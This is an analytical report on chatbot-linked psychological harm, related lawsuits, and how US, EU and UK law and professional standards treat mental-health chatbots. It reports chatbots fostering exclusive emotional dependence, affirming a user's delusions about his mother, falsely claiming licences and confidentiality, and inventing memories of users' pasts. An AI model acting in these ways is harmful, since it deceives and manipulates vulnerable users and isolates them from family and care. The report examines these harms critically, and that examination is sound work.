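In October 2026, Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reported new research under a headline that said chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The research, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), is a synthesis of existing literature, with no new patients, experiment or survey. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira describe it as an interpretation made "in the absence of system-level empirical data".

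Maurich Novelli and colleagues write that earlier publications have linked chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. They also report short-term benefits, and argue that chatbots may help with journaling or symptom monitoring if people treat them as limited tools. The paper argues for designing chatbots differently but provides no new evidence that they cause harm.

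Reviews can make the evidence look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues say they analyzed 35 "reported instances" in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of AI use. In their table of cases, Ms. A is one instance, the 38 Danish patients are another, and a review of 36 cases from the press is a third. The table also includes opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 Chinese students. The survey's entry lists paranoia and delusions, but this is probably a copying error, because the wording closely matches the next entry and the findings beside it concern only depression and dependence.

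Chung (2026) found that press reports concentrate on the most severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Such cases cannot show what usually happens to heavy users.

### Lawsuits

A court has to decide whether a product contributed to one person's injury, not how often chatbots harm people. In American injury law a contributing cause can be enough, so a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that the person was already vulnerable. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over chat logs and internal documents that researchers never see. But a complaint contains only allegations, which the other side may dispute.

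Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count seven new lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with claims of psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. The three suits below began in 2024 or 2025, and each centers on the chatbot's closeness to the user or its memory of him.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had withdrawn from ordinary life while growing attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot had told him it loved him and, in their last exchange, asked him to come home to it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Judges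 assume for such a ruling that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026, the parties, including Google, told the court that they had agreed to settle. A settlement is not an admission of fault and normally means that no jury will weigh the evidence.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it more than in his family. His parents list ChatGPT's persistent memory among the features they say OpenAI designed to create dependence. In one reply they quote, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the side of him he chose to show, whereas it had "seen it all" and was still there. This memory-like reply was partly accurate, since Adam had told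 ChatGPT things he kept from his family, but ChatGPT used those disclosures to rank itself above his brother.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, and their descriptions could both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and, between those messages, encourage a boy to confide only in it. A jury would need to read the conversations in sequence, since a count of referrals or a selection of the worst replies wouldn't show which had more influence.

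The third suit concerns Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions and directed them at her. For example, when she got angry after he switched off a shared printer, the chatbot reportedly described her response as that of "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Press reports said he had turned on ChatGPT's memory, which would have let the same story continue across conversations. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. Soelberg had a history of harmful drinking and a previous suicide attempt, according to Abesadze and colleagues' table.

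As of early 2026, no court had ruled in either suit against OpenAI on whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's conversations comes from videos he posted, and his mother's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full logs. Those logs could show whether he or ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was spying on him.

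## Where a personal reflection becomes health care: laws, regulators and professional standards

Courts usually get involved only after a chatbot user has been harmed. Regulators can act earlier, but they must first decide whether a product counts as health care. That is difficult when a chatbot talks about a user's life, because a friend and a therapist might say much the same things about the user's childhood.

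### One reply in four versions

Suppose the man in the invented case asks a general-purpose chatbot why he keeps putting off leaving his job, and the record of him mentions only his father's death. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

1. "It can feel like waiting at a window for somebody to say you may go."
2. "As a boy you waited at the window for your father, and you have been afraid of endings ever since."
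3. "You have prolonged grief disorder."
4. "Medication won't help with this. Put off seeing your doctor and write your father a letter every evening instead."

The line about permission is figurative. The man may infer from it that the chatbot has understood him, but it contains no claim about his past that anybody would need to check. Medical regulators would not treat the line as health care, although rules on companion chatbots might still apply to the product.

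The interpretation of his past contains two claims. The first is that he waited at a window, which would take a record or a relative's memory to confirm. The second is that this waiting explains his fear of endings, which is so hard to establish that a careful therapist would suggest it only as a possibility. Medical law has little to do with false claims about a person's past. European data protection law is more relevant because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to correct it. That could help if the software saved the claim about the window as a note about him.

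If a chatbot tells him that he has a disorder, he may conclude that he is ill. The American criteria for prolonged grief disorder, a recognised diagnosis, require that an adult was bereaved at least a year ago and has felt intense longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them nearly every day for the past month, along with several other symptoms. Putting off a resignation is not one of those symptoms, so a clinician would need to interview him. Software sold to make this diagnosis would normally be a medical device, and a person who made it without a licence might be breaking the law.

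The advice about treatment could lead him to cancel an appointment. Justifying it would require knowledge of his medical history and evidence that the letters work at least as well as the care they replace. Device and licensing laws exist largely to control advice like this. But one chatbot could write all four replies within a minute, and regulators mostly classify a whole product by its purpose instead of judging each reply.

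### Mistaking a conversation for treatment

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described patients in research studies who assumed that the researchers had chosen every procedure to benefit them personally, an error that became known as the *therapeutic misconception*. With chatbots, it means mistaking an interaction for treatment when nobody designed, tested or supervised it as treatment. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) compares people who use chatbots for therapy to experimental subjects who never gave informed consent. This comparison is too favorable to the companies, because a proper experiment would record what happened to the subjects.

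Some chatbots have encouraged users' mistaken belief that they are in treatment. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* cites an investigation in which chatbots from Character.AI and Meta claimed to be licensed professionals, made up licence numbers and promised confidentiality, although the companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the chats for training and marketing. In June 2025, consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general that the companies' warnings were small and vague. Even without a false claim to a licence, somebody who has talked to a chatbot about his father every evening for a month and now sleeps better could easily feel that he is in treatment.

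Lawmakers often respond by requiring a notice that the user is talking to an AI. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a notice corrects the therapeutic misconception. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study in which Yidan Yin and colleagues showed people replies to their accounts of a difficult situation, and varied whether the replies were labelled as written by a human or an AI. People felt less heard by replies labelled as AI. A label can weaken a reply's emotional effect, at least at first, but the study does not show that it would lead anyone to see a doctor sooner. Gustav Kuhn's experiments are discouraging, because many people still believed in a performer's psychic powers after learning that he was a magician.

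Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed the question in November 2025. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records participants' opinions rather than experimental results. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told the committee that Therabot's design continually signals that it is a tool. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He said regulators may have to limit what such systems do. Another speaker pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts.

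A notice that the chatbot is an AI may also repeat what the user already knows. Ms. A understood how language models work before she became convinced that ChatGPT could help her reach her dead brother. The man needs to know that nobody has tested this chatbot as a treatment and that no clinician reads its replies. Researchers could randomly assign users to see a message saying this, a plain AI notice or no notice, then offer everyone a free counselling appointment and count how many in each group attend.

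### Where the FDA draws the line

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. National Law Review explains that the FDA infers a product's intended use from its maker's claims, labelling and advertising, and from how the product presents its features to users.

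FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued in January, classifies apps partly by how their makers word their claims. A maker can claim that an app promotes relaxation or helps people manage stress, but a claim that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder" takes it outside the wellness category. Some claims that name a condition are still allowed, such as that software for tracking sleep, work and exercise may, as part of a healthy lifestyle, help people live well with anxiety. The guidance also has a stricter list that rules out references to specific diseases, but it appears in a passage about sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so it is unclear how far it applies to a chatbot.

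The wellness policy also covers only low-risk products. It excludes products that are invasive or implanted, or that involve a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of excluded products include sunlamps, lasers and a device that stimulates the brain. A chatbot that strengthens delusions could arguably be excluded too, although none of these examples resembles a chatbot. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, so a company can comply without any evidence that its app helps anybody.

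Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives three examples in order of increasing risk. An app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress is not a device. An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety may be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against it. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside care from a clinician, needs FDA oversight. These distinctions work well for software with fixed content, but a chatbot sold for stress relief can go from a motivational tip to a course of therapy in one conversation. It is also unclear whether a sentence the chatbot generates counts as a claim by its maker.

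The November 2025 meeting did not settle this. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, left broadly available AI tools, including the chatbots that most people use, out of the discussion. The committee instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought it could help people in rural areas and other places with few services. They also wanted its label to state that the AI is not a human therapist, warn against overuse and explain how its makers had shown that it worked. They considered waitlists a poor comparison for trials, and Therabot's trial used one.

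The committee was more worried about selling such a chatbot without a prescription. It saw the greatest risk in a hypothetical version that would diagnose and treat several conditions in people who felt sad but had not seen a clinician. Members judged that AI could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts. Some people already use general-purpose chatbots in much this way, although those chatbots are not labeled for diagnosis or treatment.

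Public speakers disagreed about the line between wellness and mental health products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the two overlap and that users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, said wellness products can stay low-risk under the existing rules. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, reported that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them. Zuckerman has the better argument on this point, because a company can control its advertising but not how serious a user's troubles become.

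In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper describing an approach that would consider more closely what a product does. It rates risk on two scales, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first covers the AI's activity, from giving information without directing anyone, through directing actions, to acting on its own. The second covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The invented window memory would rank below the advice to put off seeing a doctor on the first scale, but it could rank high on the second, for example if the man blamed a living relative for something that never happened.

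The paper also proposes evaluating AI somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors, with knowledge tests, simulated patients and later re-evaluation. But it applies only to medical devices, so a chatbot might never face these tests if its maker claims no medical purpose. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

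### Five state laws

American states license therapists, so they can restrict AI therapy without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. They have chosen quite different tests for what to restrict.

| State | Took effect | What brings a chatbot under the law | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Its maker presents it as able to provide therapy or help treat a condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can | Must disclose that it is an AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data |
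| Nevada | July 2025 | Its maker presents it as able to provide professional mental health care, or programs it specifically to do so | Prohibited |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Somebody provides or advertises it as therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| New York | November 2025 | Its design simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue | Regular AI notices; a procedure for suicidal users |
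| California | January 2026 | It gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | A procedure for suicidal users; AI notices where people might be misled; extra protection for minors |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) is among the strictest laws on AI in therapy. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Southern Illinois Now reports that the Act passed both chambers unanimously and that violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, it applies to anyone who serves Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based.

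The Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, but it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A journaling app could therefore probably print the window sentence legally under the heading "reflection", but it would break the law by printing it under the heading "therapy". The heading matters because the word "therapy" encourages the therapeutic misconception, but it does not affect whether the sentence is true.

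Utah's test depends partly on what a reasonable person would believe, so it is harder for a company to rely on a disclaimer that its product contradicts. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* warns that companies can otherwise present therapy as "life advice, coaching, and support".

New York and California regulate companion chatbots even when nobody mentions health. New York's definition includes memory but also requires the other features in the table. That combination is sensible because memory alone did not make people feel closer to a chatbot in the randomised trials. A general-purpose chatbot may still fall outside New York's law if it seldom asks emotional questions unprompted, or if its maker did not design it to simulate a relationship. California's law depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could cover ChatGPT or Claude, although it exempts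 chatbots used only for tasks such as customer service.

New York's notice must appear at the start of an interaction (though only once a day is required) and then at least every three hours. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. A ten-minute conversation will end before a three-hour reminder is due. Neither law prohibits a chatbot from inventing details of a user's childhood. A separate California law, also in effect since January 2026, forbids AI to imply that its advice comes from a licensed health professional. That would cover a chatbot that claims a licence, but not one that only states its guesses with confidence.

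### Europe and the UK

Whether the European Union's medical device law applies to software depends mainly on the maker's stated purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, as shown by the label, instructions, advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. The law excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing, and general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. An app that claims to treat depression would need a conformity assessment, but a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice may not.

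The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban can apply to products with no medical purpose. But a chatbot that invents a memory because the words fit is hard to describe as purposefully deceptive. Since August 2026, makers have also had to tell people that they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter requirements for AI in medical devices will start in August 2027 at the earliest.

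In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has taken a similar position to the FDA's. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted for or directed at a medical purpose probably is one. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, classification depends on what a product does as well as its intended purpose, so software that tailors treatment to each patient can be a medical device when a page of static advice is not.

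A general-purpose chatbot can therefore avoid device law in all three places because its maker does not sell it as treatment. It can also avoid the Illinois and Nevada restrictions if nobody offers it as therapy or programs it specifically for that purpose. Ordinary law on negligence and misleading advertising still applies, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show, but usually after the harm has happened.

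### What professionals and companies promise

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps, regardless of their legal category. It accepts that these tools may have a supporting role, but advises people not to rely on them for psychological treatment and to guard against unhealthy dependence on them. It also calls for randomised trials and stronger protection for children and other vulnerable people. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the advisory.

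Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association went further at the FDA meeting, saying that no high-quality evidence shows that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That gives too little weight to Therabot's randomised trial, but it is fairer as a description of ordinary chatbots, for which the evidence is much weaker.

Companies' own rules sometimes go beyond the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Its published rules for its models discourage them from promoting isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support. Replika's terms state that it does not provide health care.

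A rule against emotional reliance can guide how a company trains a model, and outsiders can test whether the model follows it. A statement that a product is not health care, by contrast, mainly protects the company, because it is evidence of the maker's intended purpose, though it may also be sincere. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI described it as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but users who upload their test results may well want a diagnosis.

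### Who loses if the rules are strict?

Some people who talk to a chatbot about grief or depression have no therapist. At the FDA meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that self-guided digital tools work for untreated people with mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Jacobson warned against making such products prescription-only. Even *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, which calls for drug-style approval before release, accepts that chatbots can be excellent supportive therapists for people under everyday stress. The paper also describes its collection of harms as anecdotal, so the collection can't show that the harms outweigh this benefit.

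The objection can be made more exact. Suppose a ban takes away a chatbot whose average benefit is C. A share p of its users then find human therapy with an average benefit of H, and the others get nothing. The ban leaves people better off on average only if

p × H > C

Suppose the chatbot improves depression by 0.4 standard deviations and therapy improves it by 0.8. A ban would then help on average only if p, the chance that a user would get therapy instead, were more than 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. The 0.4 is close to the pooled trial results for therapy chatbots compared with little or no help, but the 0.8 is invented. Fewer than a quarter of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, so banning such a chatbot would probably do more harm than good.

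But the 0.4 figure comes mostly from scripted or supervised products. If an unsupervised chatbot's benefit, minus its harms, were only 0.1, the ban would be worthwhile once more than 12.5% of users found therapy. Nobody knows the net benefit of general-purpose chatbots. An average can also hide a few severe injuries among many small benefits, and a regulator may reasonably give those injuries more weight.

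Members of the FDA committee also raised the concern that poorer patients could end up with chatbots while others are treated by people. An insurer or health service could use a cheap chatbot as a reason not to hire therapists. This concern is a good argument against counting a chatbot as equivalent care, but a weaker argument for taking it away from someone who has no other help available at the time.

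The Illinois Act mainly restricts products and professionals that offer therapy, including products whose makers might be willing to test them. It does not stop residents from telling ChatGPT about their problems. After the Act passed, Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois and complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but not general-purpose chatbots. Slingshot has a commercial interest, but its complaint has some merit, because a rule that applies only to companies that say they offer therapy gives them a reason to describe their products differently.

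Slow approval has a similar effect. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* quotes a journalist who observed that most companies must choose between seeking FDA approval and staying relevant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful products. A faster route would help only if it still required evidence. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out at the FDA meeting that companies may use an authorisation to shield themselves from harmed patients. Authorising a weak product could therefore leave its users worse off than not authorising it.

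### Changing the reply instead of banning the product

Some remedies would work however the law classifies the chatbot. For example, a chatbot could label its inferences as guesses: "You've told me that your father died, but not what your childhood was like, so this is only a guess. Are you waiting for somebody's permission to leave?" This keeps the useful idea without inventing details about the user's past, and it doesn't reduce access to support. But users will probably stop noticing the words "this is only a guess" if every reply contains them, so the chatbot should use them only for claims about a person's past or health. No trial has tested whether such wording prevents false memories.

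When a reply relies on saved memory, the software could show the stored note beside it, with its date and whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned the detail. The origin matters because memory tools sometimes save details the chatbot invented. The display should also make clear when no note supports a statement about the past, since an invented detail may have no note behind it. Current source links can't do this reliably if they omit some of what shaped a reply. People who share a device might not want private notes on the screen, so the evidence should be one tap away instead of always visible.

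The FDA's wellness guidance allows a product to suggest that a professional evaluation may be helpful, as long as it does not name a disease or describe a result as abnormal. This works for a wristband that records an unusual reading, but in a conversation, a complete ban on naming conditions could keep a depressed person from learning that depression is treatable. A better rule would let the chatbot explain a condition and its criteria when somebody asks, but not declare whether the user has it. The manic patient who asked ChatGPT about mania needed the explanation it gave, but not the reassurance.

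Referral to other people also needs care. The FDA committee suggested a button that would connect a patient to further help with a single tap. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company, described an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation raises concerns about abuse or harm, and argued that regulators must require enough counsellors for the number of users. Both ideas are better than telling someone to "reach out", advice that hurt one interviewee who had nobody to contact. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also propose, but do not test, prompts to take a break or go to sleep during very intensive use. Sleep is a sensible target because all three patients in the detailed case reports had lost a lot of it.

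Regulators could check such designs without first deciding how to classify the product. At the FDA meeting, researchers from MIT asked the agency to require companies to give model access to independent testers, who could simulate patients in a crisis. The same testers could play a man who asks about his job and mentions his dead father, continue for a hundred messages, and count how often the chatbot invents a memory, gives a diagnosis or advises against seeing a doctor. If the chatbot gave any diagnoses, a company that sells it for "reflection" would have to explain them.
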